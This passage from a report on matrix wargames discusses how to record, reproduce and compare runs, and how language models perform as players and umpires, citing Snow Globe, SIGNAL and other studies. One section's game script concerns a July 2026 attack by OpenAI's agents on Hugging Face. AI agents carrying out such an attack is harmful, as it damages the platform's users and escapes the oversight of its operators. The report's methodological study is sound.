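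| | October 2008 | November 2008 | June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 from 8 organizations | 9 | 56 from 27 organizations, including 12 facilitators and observers |
| Written responses | Typed by each team and collected on memory sticks | Handwritten by each person, one sheet per turn | Typed on networked laptops and projected for everyone |
| Discussion | Each team presented all its responses together | One event at a time | One event at a time |
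| Reported results | 50 critical issues under 7 themes | Findings in 10 areas | Findings by letter report; several participants asked for their own responses |

The changes solved practical problems. Collecting the memory sticks and printing their contents had delayed the first game, but the network gave the organizers every response as soon as a team saved it. Discussing one event at a time took longer but explored each issue more thoroughly. Some participants complained of long waits for the results of the earlier games, so the organizers arranged with the sponsor to send everyone the third report.

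The first game exposed confusion about how intelligence would reach the people who needed it, so the organizers invited intelligence agencies to the third. The second showed that some areas could not be protected against certain threats without floating barriers, which the planners later deployed. The 50 issues came from a closing discussion in which participants named what they thought mattered. Some participants may have known about these problems for months, and Zegers does not describe any list of gaps that the planners already knew about. Zegers says that when rigorous data collection conflicted with helping the planners, the organizers usually chose to help.

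These exercises are also weak evidence about matrix games in this report's sense. The method came from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, which had adapted Engle's game and later dropped the name because little of the original remained. Its rules allowed a facilitator to settle disputes with odds and dice, but nobody did so in the Canadian games. The facilitators usually decided beforehand how each turn would end. The games also had no red team, a group that plays the adversary, partly because its unpredictable moves might have crowded out the issues the organizers wanted to cover. Zegers accepts that a red team could have uncovered unexpected issues. The surprises came mainly from the organizers, who announced in the last turn of the first game that a bomb had destroyed the marine operations center.

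Mitchard and Ng, who worked for the Australian organization, stay closer to Engle's rules. They report on two parallel games with the same scenario and roles. Officials from several government departments played Australia's strategic planners in one game, and senior military planners played them in the other. The record of each turn showed whether an action had failed, succeeded or partly succeeded, and which earlier results had supported or opposed it.

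From this record, the researchers counted each plan's tasks, its intended effects and the links between them.

| | Government departments | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 24 | 13 |
| Effects | 16 | 11 |
| Links between tasks and effects | 35 | 23 |
| Links per effect | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Links per task | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Need for coordination between agencies | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Each military task served more purposes, and the military plan demanded more coordination between agencies. The games also diverged quickly, with the departments' game turning to dialogue and the military one becoming confrontational. Because there was only one game of each kind, the difference may reflect the individuals as much as their professions. The researchers measured how the plans fitted together but not whether anybody had expected the moves in them, and a plan can have many links without containing anything new.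 The researchers also found that data collection was slow and prone to error, and that adjudication was sometimes arbitrary.

The trial of *ISIS Crisis* is the closest of the three to the format described here, since the umpire often settled arguments with dice. The Canadian defense researchers tested the game in late 2014. The political scientist Rex Brynen had developed it with Mouat. VICE News describes six teams playing the Islamic State, the Iraqi government, the Kurdish regional government, Sunni militias, Iran and the United States. The Iraqi government tried to improve its air force and failed. The Islamic State smuggled a chemical weapon into Mosul, where it met American special forces. An Iraqi offensive to retake Fallujah collapsed despite American air support.

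Nearly all the players reviewed the game favorably, and the researchers credited it with "useful observations". According to Nerdist's *Can Gaming Improve Strategic Military Planning?*, many participants learned more about the social, political and economic sides of the conflict. Both statements come from press accounts of the researchers' report, and neither mentions a count of new moves. A player can also learn something without producing a new idea, for example by finding out that Sunni militias distrust Baghdad, which every specialist in the room already knew.

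### What transcripts add

A log keeps the proposals put to the group as the recorder wrote them down, while a transcript also keeps the offers that players made, refused and changed beforehand. For *Polimatrix*, Gledhill, Zhu and Zwarts (2025) recorded nine sessions of a game about the early stages of the Russia-Ukraine war. Software transcribed the talk, and the researchers corrected the text and labeled parts of it by hand, marking, for example, where a player opened a negotiation, tested an offer or replied to one.

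A log of results would record an agreement but not the demands that preceded it. For example, one player proposed exchanging prisoners of war, and the opponent was willing only if the first player's forces left Crimea. The first player refused, but the two later reached an agreement. In the AI game, a record of the negotiations could show that the US government's players had asked for inspectors at every Chinese cluster before they settled for one.

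Transcripts also correct errors of memory. Gledhill and colleagues cite conversation research finding that people's recollections of an exchange often differ from what they said. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising relied largely on memory to identify recurring patterns, so recordings of their games would have been a valuable check.

The study's main comparison, between inexperienced and experienced players, is harder to interpret. Inexperienced players talked directly about the game in front of them, asking, for example, "do you want to negotiate?", while experienced players asked what others thought and discussed wider strategy. But the sessions with mostly inexperienced players were all face to face, and those with mostly experienced players were all online. Most players in the face-to-face sessions also spoke English as an additional language, whereas native speakers were the majority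 in three of the four online sessions. The researchers read the online players' more frequent use of first names as attention to other people's status, but people on a video call could equally use names to show whom they are addressing.

*Polimatrix* is also similar to the matrix game described here, but not the same. Players chose from a table of actions with listed costs, and the riskier actions needed a majority of the adjudicators' votes. The researchers did not look for unexpected moves, and they had not yet tested their proposal that players analyze extracts from their own transcripts after a game.

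Full transcripts are long. The nine sessions lasted just under 14 hours and produced about 104,000 words, so a three-hour game at the same rate would produce about 22,000. Some officials will also speak less freely if they know a machine is recording them. A group can save effort by using the transcript only where the log is unclear, especially to find out who first raised an unexpected move and what the others said when they heard it. The Canadian organizers similarly put observers in the teams' separate rooms because important discussion might never reach the written response.

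### Hindsight, failed rolls and vivid stories

People can draw the wrong conclusions even from a complete log. None of the studies above tested a way to prevent this, so the remedies here are based on reasoning.

Once the inspection bargain has succeeded and shaped four turns of play, it may look inevitable, and an expert who never listed it may sincerely remember having considered it. Hindsight can also make a lucky gamble look brilliant. The sealed list guards against false memories, since only moves written on it count as expected. Removing the rolls and results from the coders' copy keeps the coders from crediting a move for having succeeded. Players can also note, before each roll, whether they had expected the move.

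A good idea can fail because of a bad dice roll, so analysts who study only successful moves will miss some good ideas. They will also miss a larger share of the unexpected moves than of the expected ones, because groups tend to give unfamiliar proposals lower odds. Suppose six of a game's 36 arguments are unexpected and each has a 50 percent chance of success, while the other 30 each have a 70 percent chance. On average, 3 unexpected moves and 21 expected ones will succeed, so unexpected moves make up 17 percent of the proposals but only 12.5 percent of the successes. Coders should therefore score all proposals, whether or not they succeed. For each unexpected move that failed, the experts can say what would probably have followed if it had worked.

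People tend to remember vivid moves better than dull ones that mattered more. Those who hear about the trial of *ISIS Crisis* will probably remember the chemical weapon in Mosul better than the Kurdish team's efforts to professionalize its army. The same could happen in the AI game if hackers steal a model in one turn and the chip-producing state starts publishing its orders in another. The theft is more dramatic, but every laboratory may use the published orders in its later arguments. A closing discussion like the one in Vancouver, where everyone names the main lessons, will tend to favor the theft. Before that discussion, the recorder can read out the five moves that later arguments relied on most often, and the group can explain why each mattered.

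## Repeating a matrix game and comparing the runs

The log of the example game records what seven people did in three hours, and a sponsor may ask whether seven other people would have done the same. A second team can easily repeat the procedure if the first team publishes its briefings, starting facts, turn order and method of setting odds, but the results are reproducible only if the second team also gets similar ones. Two results are comparable only if they measure the same thing. A count of unexpected moves from a matrix game and a list of storylines from Intelligence Rising might both be reproducible, but neither would confirm or contradict the other.

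### Why two runs differ

Suppose other groups start from the same briefings. In one, a chip engineer plays the Chinese laboratory and would rather improve domestic chips than ask for foreign ones, so nobody proposes the inspection bargain. Another group proposes it, but no opponent thinks of the second training cluster. In a third group, the players give the same reasons and objections as in the original game, but the umpire sets different odds. Even a group that agrees with the original odds may roll a 4 instead of an 8.

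Each difference between runs leads to others, because later arguments build on those that have already succeeded. Even if every group made the same 36 arguments in the same order, the successes and failures could form 2³⁶ patterns, or about 69 billion. The six arguments in the first turn alone could produce 64 positions at the start of the second. By the fourth turn, two runs may have little in common except their briefings.

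*Nuclear War Games* (2024), a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post, describes a wargame about a conflict between the United States and China that its organizers ran 15 times. Three runs ended in general nuclear war. Someone who watched only one run could have concluded either that such a conflict leads to general nuclear war or that it doesn't. Even 15 runs give only a rough estimate of how often it does. If they were independent plays of the same game, the 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of general nuclear war is 4 to 48 percent.

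### Judgment and dice

The inspection bargain had a 30 percent chance of success by the median of the players' estimates and a 72 percent chance by a count of reasons. Suppose half of all groups use 30 percent and the other half 72. The average chance is 51 percent, and the variance of a yes-or-no result with chance *p* is *p*(1 − *p*):

0.51 × 0.49 = 0.250

Each half lies 0.21 from the average, so differing judgment contributes:

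0.21² = 0.044

That is about 18 percent of the total variance. The dice account for the other 82 percent.

Judgment still more than doubles the bargain's chances here, but each success or failure carries so little information that the dice can hide the difference. If five groups play at each set of odds, there is a 13 percent chance that the bargain succeeds at least as often in the 30 percent groups as in the 72 percent groups. An analyst would need about 20 groups of each kind to detect the gap reliably from outcomes alone, but would notice it almost immediately if the logs included the odds. Organizers who plan to compare runs should therefore record the odds of every argument as well as its outcome.

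### How many runs a rare move needs

Chance affects which proposals a sponsor sees, even though dice don't affect whether someone proposes a move. If a move has a chance *p* of being proposed in any one run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance that a run includes the move | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of missing it in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
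| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 30% | 9 | 3% |
| 10% | 29 | 35% |
| 5% | 59 | 60% |
| 1% | 299 | 90% |

Twenty-nine runs of the example game would take about 200 players, if nobody played twice. Most sponsors will pay for far fewer runs, so they need to know what they can conclude when a move never appears. If a move is absent from ten runs, its chance per run could still be as high as 26 percent, because a move with that chance would be missing from all ten about 5 percent of the time ((1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ten runs in which no group considered sharing chips therefore don't show that such an offer is unlikely.

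The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Twenty-nine groups from the same policy institute may all overlook the same move, so a few groups with different backgrounds could reveal more.

### The International Crisis Wargame

Some researchers have redesigned wargames as experiments to get comparable runs. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on the International Crisis Wargame, which 580 people played in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power, Our State, after an equally strong neighbor had seized one of its regions. To learn how hacking affects the risk of nuclear war, the researchers varied whether a team had a cyber exploit that could disable the neighbor's nuclear command system, and whether the team learned that the neighbor could do the same to them. They randomly assigned about 29 teams to each of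 the four resulting conditions.

The organizers kept everything else as constant as they could. Facilitators read from a script and could not add information (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021, *Wargaming as a Methodology*). Each team described its plan in writing and ticked its actions on a preset list of 16. Most teams then faced a more violent version of the crisis, which did not depend on what they had done in the milder one. No opponent responded to the plans, and nobody judged whether they worked.

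This design eliminates the odds, the dice and the path that follows from them, leaving the players and the moves they choose. Random assignment spreads the players' differences across the four conditions, but it doesn't make teams behave alike. For example, one player reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of state for wanting to use nuclear weapons.

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis. In the violent one, 9 percent did, and all of those teams had the exploit. Among teams with the exploit and no vulnerability of their own, 21 percent used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 percent of teams with both the exploit and a vulnerability. Many players whose own system was vulnerable said that this made them more cautious, although some teams responded by automating the launch decision or delegating it to lower commanders. Schneider and her co-authors conclude that overconfidence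 in one's own cyber weapons is more dangerous than fear of the enemy's. Random assignment makes this better evidence about causes than a single matrix game would be, but the numbers are small, since 21 percent of about 29 teams is only six. The researchers also made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be, so that a weak exploit could not explain a finding of no effect.

For a designer of open games, the most interesting result was that over 30 percent of the teams without the exploit in the violent crisis wrote it into their plans anyway, often as the central element. Nobody could object, whereas in a matrix game an opponent could have argued that no such weapon existed, and the team would have had to win that argument to get one. The researchers learned how much people believe in cyber weapons, but the invented exploits made it harder to compare teams with and without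 the exploit.

### SIGNAL

SIGNAL, the Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands, keeps the opposing players but has no human adjudicator. According to Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, human adjudicators can introduce bias and make it impossible to repeat a game precisely. Adjudicators also could not have kept up with hundreds of online games.

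Three players, Green, Purple and Orange, compete over five rounds on a map of hexagons. They score points for infrastructure, for resources and for keeping their home territory. In each round they place tokens where they might act and lay cards face down, then decide which cards to carry out. Each card has a fixed cost and effect, and in the board version a roll of two dice settles any action that can fail. The designers avoided real countries because early tests showed that even a superficial resemblance to one changed how people played.

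In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used SIGNAL to study whether smaller, more precise nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. They analyzed 1,275 player records from 425 games. Green and Purple had only large nuclear weapons in 209 games and also had the smaller types in the other 216. The map, goals, rules and conventional forces were the same in both sets of games.

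The smaller weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by an estimated 2 percent, or by 24 percent if the last round, when players had no retaliation to fear, is left out. Neither estimate was statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out an effect. The standard error of the first estimate implies that the true effect in the game could be anything from a one-third reduction in the odds to an increase of more than half. If 425 tightly controlled games leave that much uncertainty, ten matrix games could not measure an effect of similar size.

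SIGNAL also shows that reproducible results are not always comparable. In Reddie and Goldblum's survey of similar situations, the smaller weapons did increase escalation significantly. Orange won much more often in the board version than online, although the rules were nearly the same. Letchford and his co-authors could not tell whether the players' approach or the small number of board games explained the difference.

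The contrast is even greater with the International Crisis Wargame, where 9 percent of teams in the violent crisis used nuclear weapons. Reddie and Goldblum's regression implies that players used them in about 73 percent of SIGNAL games. The percentages measure different things, because a SIGNAL game counts if either of two armed players uses a nuclear weapon in any round, while a crisis team writes a single plan. SIGNAL players were also competing for points, and a nuclear card cost about as much as other military cards. Neither percentage estimates how often real governments would use nuclear weapons.

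### What control costs

The two experiments restrict players in different ways. In the crisis game, a team could describe foreign inspectors in its written plan, but no rival government would accept or refuse them. SIGNAL players could negotiate freely, and they made alliances, broke them and agreed not to use nuclear weapons first. They could also promise inspections, but without an inspection card no one could inspect anything. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent*, which recommends experimental wargames for studying AI and nuclear risk, argues that strict rules leave room for creativity, as in chess. The diplomacy in SIGNAL supports this, though players' creativity was limited to the actions the designers provided.

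Strict rules don't guarantee that players will pursue the goals they are given, either. Some SIGNAL players tried to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, which the scoring made impossible, while others provoked their opponents for fun or used nuclear weapons at random. An umpire in a matrix game could have asked these players to explain their actions.

Fictional countries keep players from imitating what they think Beijing or Washington would do, but they would have an especially serious drawback in a game about AI competition. The arguments for and against the inspection bargain depend on Congress, existing talks and a pledge by American laboratories, so players would have much less to argue about if the countries were invented.

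Experiments also need a question in advance, so they can only test possibilities that researchers have already thought of. To test whether Chinese laboratories are more likely to offer inspections when American ones already accept them, researchers could brief many teams as the Chinese laboratory, tell half of them about the American pledge, and count the offers in each half. If the pledge raised the share of teams offering inspections from 30 to 50 percent, researchers would need about 90 teams in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

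### Designs in between

Organizers can make part of a matrix game comparable across runs and leave the rest open. No published trial compares the options below in matrix games, so they are mostly inferences from how the games work.

| Design | What becomes comparable | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Same opening, free play afterwards | The first moves that different groups choose | Little freedom, but later turns soon diverge |
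| Fixed odds for common moves | How often groups try these moves, and what follows | Players' reasons no longer affect the odds of those moves |
| Several umpires rate the same written arguments | The umpires' judgment | Extra work outside the game |
| Replay from a saved turn | The consequences of one event | Players inherit a history they did not make |
| Shared coding scheme | Types of move across runs and games | Detail |

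Even if every run starts identically, only the player who goes first acts in exactly the same situation each time, because the next player has already heard the first player's argument, which can differ between runs. Organizers can fix this by having all six roles write down their first argument before anyone speaks. Ten runs then provide 60 opening arguments made under the same conditions.

Fixed odds, as in Dstl's *Contested*, work best for moves that almost every group will try, such as tighter export rules. Organizers could also keep luck the same across groups by giving every umpire the same sealed list of percentage rolls, one for each role and turn. If the roll for the inspection bargain is 50, the bargain succeeds in a group that set the odds at 72 percent and fails in one that set them at 30. Any difference in outcome for the same argument would then come from how each group judged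 the odds.

Having several umpires rate written arguments is the cheapest way to measure judgment, because nobody has to play. Each umpire gets the action, reasons and objections from the log, without the original odds or result. Suppose three of them give these estimates:

| Argument | Umpire A | Umpire B | Umpire C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese laboratory trades inspections for chips | 30% | 50% | 65% |
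| The trailing US laboratory drops its external auditor | 60% | 80% | 35% |
| The chip-producing state publishes its orders | 70% | 90% | 50% |

Umpire B is always 20 points more optimistic than Umpire A, but they agree on which moves are easier, so an analyst can correct for the difference when comparing their games. Umpire C ranks the arguments differently, so no simple correction will work. The umpires should discuss what they believe about inspections and auditors before either result goes into a report.

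Replaying from a saved turn is more informative with new players, who can't remember the first run. Organizers could write two versions of the position after the second turn, one in which the inspection bargain succeeded and one in which Congress blocked it, and randomly assign groups to them. The International Crisis Wargame similarly starts every team's violent crisis from the same text. New players will know the saved history less well than the original players, so they need time to read the log.

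With a shared coding scheme, analysts can code moves the same way in every run. Letchford's team suggests labeling whole rounds of SIGNAL, for example as "conventional conflict" or "nuclear attack", to see how one kind of round leads to another. Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023), in *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, warn that such labels can hide who retaliated against whom. In the AI game, the label "offers verification in return for resources" would cover both the inspection bargain and a deal to exchange audit reports for computing time. Analysts could use it to count such deals across runs, but it would hide the fact that only the inspection bargain requires Congress to trust China.

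Coders need records of games run by other people, and the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative* offers a searchable archive of designs and data for replication. Its entry for the crisis game, Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game*, labels it as one-sided and without adjudication, so the teams' plans are not the results of a contest. The entry gives three to five players per team, while the published article gives four to six, so even well-documented games need checking before anyone combines their data.

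Replacing the players with language models can make a game cheaper to repeat. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses nuclear crisis experiments that do this. However, running a model more times does not add ideas from more people.

### Should wargames be reproducible?

Supporters of experimental wargames think the older practice wastes evidence. Letchford and colleagues complain that organizers almost never repeat seminar-style games with the same scenario and starting conditions, so nobody can test whether an outcome was a fluke. Schechter and colleagues add that a result has to be sound within the game before anyone asks whether it applies to the real world. If the briefing and the players both change between runs, an analyst can't tell which change mattered, however realistic the game is.

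Many practitioners disagree. According to Schechter's team, they see wargames as subjective and value realism over control. On this view, a game produces questions and insights, and a second group that behaves differently adds to them without refuting the first group. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), the report of a practitioners' working group, defines validity in a way that fits this position. In a valid game, the objectives suit gaming and drive the design, the players follow that design, and the organizers report honestly and completely. The group called these conditions necessary but not sufficient, and none of them requires a second run.

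The practitioners are right about discovery. If one group proposes the inspection bargain, analysts can examine it even if the next 50 groups never mention it. The experimenters largely accept this. Schechter and colleagues recommend observational games, which don't test hypotheses, for exploring what might happen. They also based their 16 actions on what players had commonly done in earlier political-military games. Reinhardt and colleagues list matrix games among the traditional games that generate insights. They want to use those insights to develop questions for experiments, then use the results to inform new games.

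The defense fails when a few open games are the basis for claiming that laboratories "tend to" offer inspections or that a pledge "leads to" more cooperation. Even if these claims are called insights, the one about frequency needs many runs and the one about cause needs a controlled comparison.

If a sponsor can afford only ten runs, open play is a better use of them than testing the effect of a pledge. Ten varied groups have a 65 percent chance of producing, at least once, a move that comes up in one run out of ten. If five groups instead play with the pledge and five without it, the number offering inspections must differ by at least four before a standard statistical test would treat the difference as more than luck.

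## Using language models as players or umpires

Earlier computer players needed a fixed list of moves, but language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read and respond to a move proposed in ordinary prose, even if nobody listed it in advance. A sponsor who can pay for only ten runs with people might be able to afford hundreds with language models. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the best human players are overbooked and expensive to fly in. An article in War on the Rocks argues that even a well-funded program could not run enough human games to account for differences in players' backgrounds and in their state of mind on the day.

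### One automated turn

Suppose a model plays each of the six roles in the example game. It is the third turn, and the inspection bargain has succeeded.

1. A program sends the model playing the trailing US laboratory its briefing, the established facts and the log so far. It asks for an action, an intended effect and three reasons.
2. The model replies that the laboratory drops its external auditor and so releases its next system two months early. It argues that no court can enforce the White House accord, that money is running out, and that the auditor has fallen behind schedule.
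3. The program asks the other five models why the move might fail. One replies that large customers will refuse a system without an auditor's report. Another points out that nothing in the log mentions a late auditor, so the program strikes out that reason.
4. Three separate calls to an umpire model return odds of 40, 50 and 55 percent, and the program takes the median, 50.
5. An ordinary random-number generator produces 62, so the move fails.
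6. The program records that the laboratory keeps its auditor because customers insist on one. The next player's model receives the longer log.

This takes nine model calls per argument, or 324 for a game of 36 arguments. The log is the weak point, because the invented delay could have been treated as an established fact in every later move if nobody had caught it.

### Snow Globe

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) presented an early demonstration called Snow Globe. It is free software from IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Either a person or a model can fill each of the main roles, which are preparing the scenario, playing, adjudicating and analyzing the game. Each model player gets a persona, a short description of the character's outlook. The umpire model turns the players' plans into a story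 of what happens next. The designers found that adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to produce events no player had planned. The software has no step for objections, odds or dice, so it automates free adjudication rather than a matrix game.

The umpire sometimes repeated its previous story or invented plans that no player had stated. Hogan and Brennen nevertheless call hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, the key to open-ended play. Letting the model invent things is reasonable for the events that follow a move, which somebody has to make up, but it is a poor policy for the reasons in a matrix game, which have to rest on established facts.

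In one demonstration, a single model stood in for a group responding to an AI incident. It finished in under a minute, while people need 20 minutes or more. In another, models led two fictional countries that both wanted the same province. "Doves" had instructions to avoid war at all costs, while "hawks" had instructions to put national goals first, even if that meant war.

| Leaders | Runs that ended in armed conflict |
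|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 |
| A dove and a hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Two hawks | 14 of 20 |

Chance could easily explain the gap between 1 and 4, but not the rise to 14. Hogan and Brennen conclude that repeated runs can reveal causal links between personalities and outcomes, though they warn against trusting the exact frequencies. The test mainly shows that the models followed their instructions, since the hawks' instructions mentioned starting a war. Each run was also a single move covering a year, so neither leader could react to the other.

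Later work returned to human players. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that In-Q-Tel and the CIA ran in April 2025, in which six people worked with AI assistants that had personas such as "Pacifist" and "Tactician". Three-quarters of those surveyed said the assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Apparently only four people answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. They were also comparing the suggestions with their own ideas, which is a much easier test to pass than comparison with a list of expected moves written by experts.

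In earlier testing, a small model often leaned toward diplomacy even when its persona called for something else, and a larger model did this less. A group that uses a small model to play an aggressive government could therefore mistake the model's tendency toward diplomacy for a finding about that government.

War Room (2026) reports that instructors in a few seminars at the US Army War College have also tried using language models to speed up adjudication, after games with strict rules produced mixed results.

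### Where research has concentrated

*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of AI in wargames. It rates the freedom of players and adjudicators separately, which gives four kinds of game.

| | Adjudicator follows fixed rules | Adjudicator judges freely |
|---|---|---|
| **Players have fixed options** | Chess, Go and StarCraft, where older AI methods work well | Early free *Kriegsspiel*; few AI studies |
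| **Players can be creative** | *Diplomacy* with open negotiation; popular for testing language models | Matrix games such as *ISIS Crisis*; few attempts at automation |

The studies date from 2020 to 2025, when research moved sharply toward games that give players more freedom. Matlin and colleagues attribute this shift to language models. Freedom for adjudicators has received less attention, partly because games with fixed rules are easy to score and repeat. Evidence about models as players therefore applies only partly to matrix games, where someone must also judge whether a move the rules don't list works.

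The review warns that open-ended games carry more risk because they put fewer limits on what a model can propose or rule. It also says that military organizations have begun to use language models for insight into real decisions, and it calls for more research on safety and on explaining what models do. An umpire model in a matrix game can always give a fluent reason for its odds, but the reason doesn't show how the model arrived at them.

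### Models compared with human players

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with groups of students in four simulations. Three lasted two rounds and concerned the Middle East, the Arctic, and tensions among the United States, China and Taiwan. The fourth was about a wildfire and lasted one round. Each group represented one actor and made one economic, one security and one political choice per round from menus of three to six options. The models received the same background material and menus.

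| Model | Same choice as the students, round 1 | Same choice, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Random picks would match the students' choices 17 percent of the time on a menu of six and 33 percent on a menu of three. Four of the six models clearly beat chance in the first round, but all six scored near chance in the second.

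The study's design may explain much of the drop. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, whereas a model given the printed prompt had to cover both rounds in one answer. The same model also decided for every government, so no separate players could surprise one another. The study doesn't report how often two student groups in the same role would agree, and if they would agree only half the time, 54 percent would be an excellent score.

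Solopova and colleagues also found that the models' explanations emphasized stability and cooperation and contained little adversarial reasoning. The most common label, "strategic stability and de-escalation", covered about a third of explanations. Its definition includes deterrence and the balance of power, so it could apply to hawkish arguments as well as dovish ones. The label counts are therefore weak evidence that models are too peaceful to play a ruthless laboratory.

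*Human vs. Machine* (2024) used experts instead of students, in a two-move game about a fictional crisis near Taiwan. According to Matlin and colleagues, the models in that study reasoned unreliably, made things up and broke rules. Those models are now old. In both studies, the human players chose from listed actions, so neither study can show whether models propose moves that people miss.

### Models as umpires

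In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested umpires in a game much closer to a matrix game. Players gave an action, an estimate of its odds, and reasons for and against. A 20-sided die settled the result. The players followed a script about the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, so Epstein could have different umpires judge the same 378 actions with the same rolls.

In one example, a player claims a 60 percent chance of success. Under the rulebook, the target is (100 − 60)/5 + 1 = 9, and the roll gets a bonus of 2 because there are two more reasons for the action than against it. A roll of 10 becomes 12, and the action succeeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging without the rulebook, sets a target of 12 and adds no bonus, so the same roll fails. The action's chance of success is 70 percent under the rules and 45 percent under Gemini's ruling.

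Epstein then had each model judge all the actions again. The table shows how many outcomes changed even though the die rolls had not.

| Umpire's freedom | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts the rulebook's odds | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Sets the odds alone | 15.9% | 13.5% |

Replacing one model with the other changed only about three percentage points more than this, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. A group that wants consistent rulings should therefore focus more on whether the model starts from a rule than on which model it uses.

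Consistent rulings can still be wrong. Epstein had no human umpires to compare with and doesn't claim that any ruling was right. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its author runs a consultancy that designs wargames. The rulebook also starts from the player's own estimate, which works with a script, but live players would soon learn to claim 95 percent.

A panel of four models from different companies changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. Most of the changes canceled out, so successes rose only from 271 to 279, and a sponsor who checked only the overall success rate would have seen almost no difference. Disagreement among the models did not predict which outcomes would change, and no model ever answered "not sure", although that was an option. Organizers therefore can't rely on wide disagreement among models to identify the rulings that need discussion.

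Some conclusions depended heavily on the umpire. One of the exercise's published findings was based on 15 rulings, and its frequency changed whenever a model judged the actions again. Another was based on 190 rulings and changed in only one game of one repeat. In the example game, any claim about what follows from the inspection bargain depends on a single ruling.

Epstein did not test whether odds change with the wording or order of the reasons. He cites research which found that models grading written answers can favor longer answers, answers in a particular position, and text they wrote themselves. An umpire model might have the same biases. A group can check by taking 20 arguments from an old log and asking the model for odds on four versions of each: the original, one with the reasons in reverse order, one in plain words, and one in polished prose. The group should repeat each request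 several times, since the odds will vary somewhat even when the text stays the same. The bias toward a model's own writing is also a good reason not to use one model as both player and umpire.

### What hundreds of runs measure

Suppose one model plays the example game 500 times and the inspection bargain appears in 300 of the runs. The margin of error on that 60 percent rate is about 4 percentage points, but it applies only to this model with these prompts. The result doesn't mean that 60 percent of human groups would propose the bargain, because human groups differ in training, memory and ambition, while the 500 runs all use the same trained system. Personas add some variety, but in an early trial of Snow Globe, assistants that its designers had tailored to different people behaved surprisingly alike.

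Another article in War on the Rocks therefore argues that games between language models provide data about the models, not about the human behavior behind conflict. Designers can also use the models to rehearse a game before people play it. If the models offer inspections in nearly every run, the briefing may be hinting at that answer, and the designer can rewrite it. Organizers could also add the models' proposals to the experts' list of expected moves, which would make it harder for a human group to make a move that counts as a surprise.

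The model's own frequencies may also change over time, because a company can update a model without changing its name. Epstein did his repeat runs six weeks after the first ones and had not fixed the exact versions, so updates may have caused part of the change he measured. A group can avoid this by downloading a model and keeping the copy. Snow Globe can run on a laptop this way, though the small model its designers used was the one that drifted toward diplomacy. A saved copy will still give different answers from run to run if the software randomizes them, as Snow Globe does on purpose.

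According to Defense One (2025), AI is fairly safe for familiar topics, where people can cross-check the results, and riskiest when designers build a new game about a poorly understood problem. A new matrix game about AI competition falls in the riskiest category.

### Whether models should play at all

Ellison and Shepherd (2025) argue in *Might wargaming be another instance where "Anything you can do, AI can do better"?* that AI tools should only support human play. They see a wargame as a thought experiment in which people form an understanding of a situation and act on it. The main product is insight into how the players think. If a game is meant to assess and improve human decisions, replacing the players removes the decisions being studied.

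Ellison and Shepherd also point out that two players can make the same choice for different reasons. So even a model that matched every choice the students made in Solopova's study might not reason as they did. Ellison and Shepherd would instead use AI to produce realistic documents and video, check that the rules allow a full range of decisions, and analyze recordings of play.

Their conclusion holds only if its condition is met. Ellison (2023) put it more bluntly in slides for an earlier talk: AI "can never replace a human when only a human will do". This is true by definition and leaves open when that is the case. Their account also fits matrix games imperfectly, since it requires players to know in advance the rules that decide success. Players know those rules if success is decided by counting reasons, but not if it is decided by a vote on the odds.

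Matlin and colleagues argue that language models are rapidly approaching human experts in strategic planning and will one day surpass them. If they are right, a sponsor looking for good moves would have little reason to insist on human players. But this is a forecast, and choosing the same options as students is not a test of expertise. Skill would also not answer Ellison and Shepherd's objection, because an excellent planner can be bad at predicting what a tired official would do.

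Whether to use language models should depend on the purpose of the game. A system exploration game needs the specialists whose thinking it is meant to bring out. In an innovation game, it doesn't matter who or what proposes an option, as long as people can judge it afterwards. The role of "the AI" is a special case because a language model's behavior is at least related to the subject. But a model playing a dangerous future system is following a description of one, much as the hawks in Snow Globe followed the descriptions they were given.

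### Four jobs for a model

These recommendations are inferences from the studies above, since none of them compares the four jobs in a matrix game.

| Job | What it adds | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Objector | Reasons a uniform group may miss | A person confirms that each objection uses an established fact |
| Recorder | A fuller log at little cost | Players correct each entry before the next argument |
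| One of several odds-setters | An estimate independent of rank in the room | Repeat the request with the reasons reordered |
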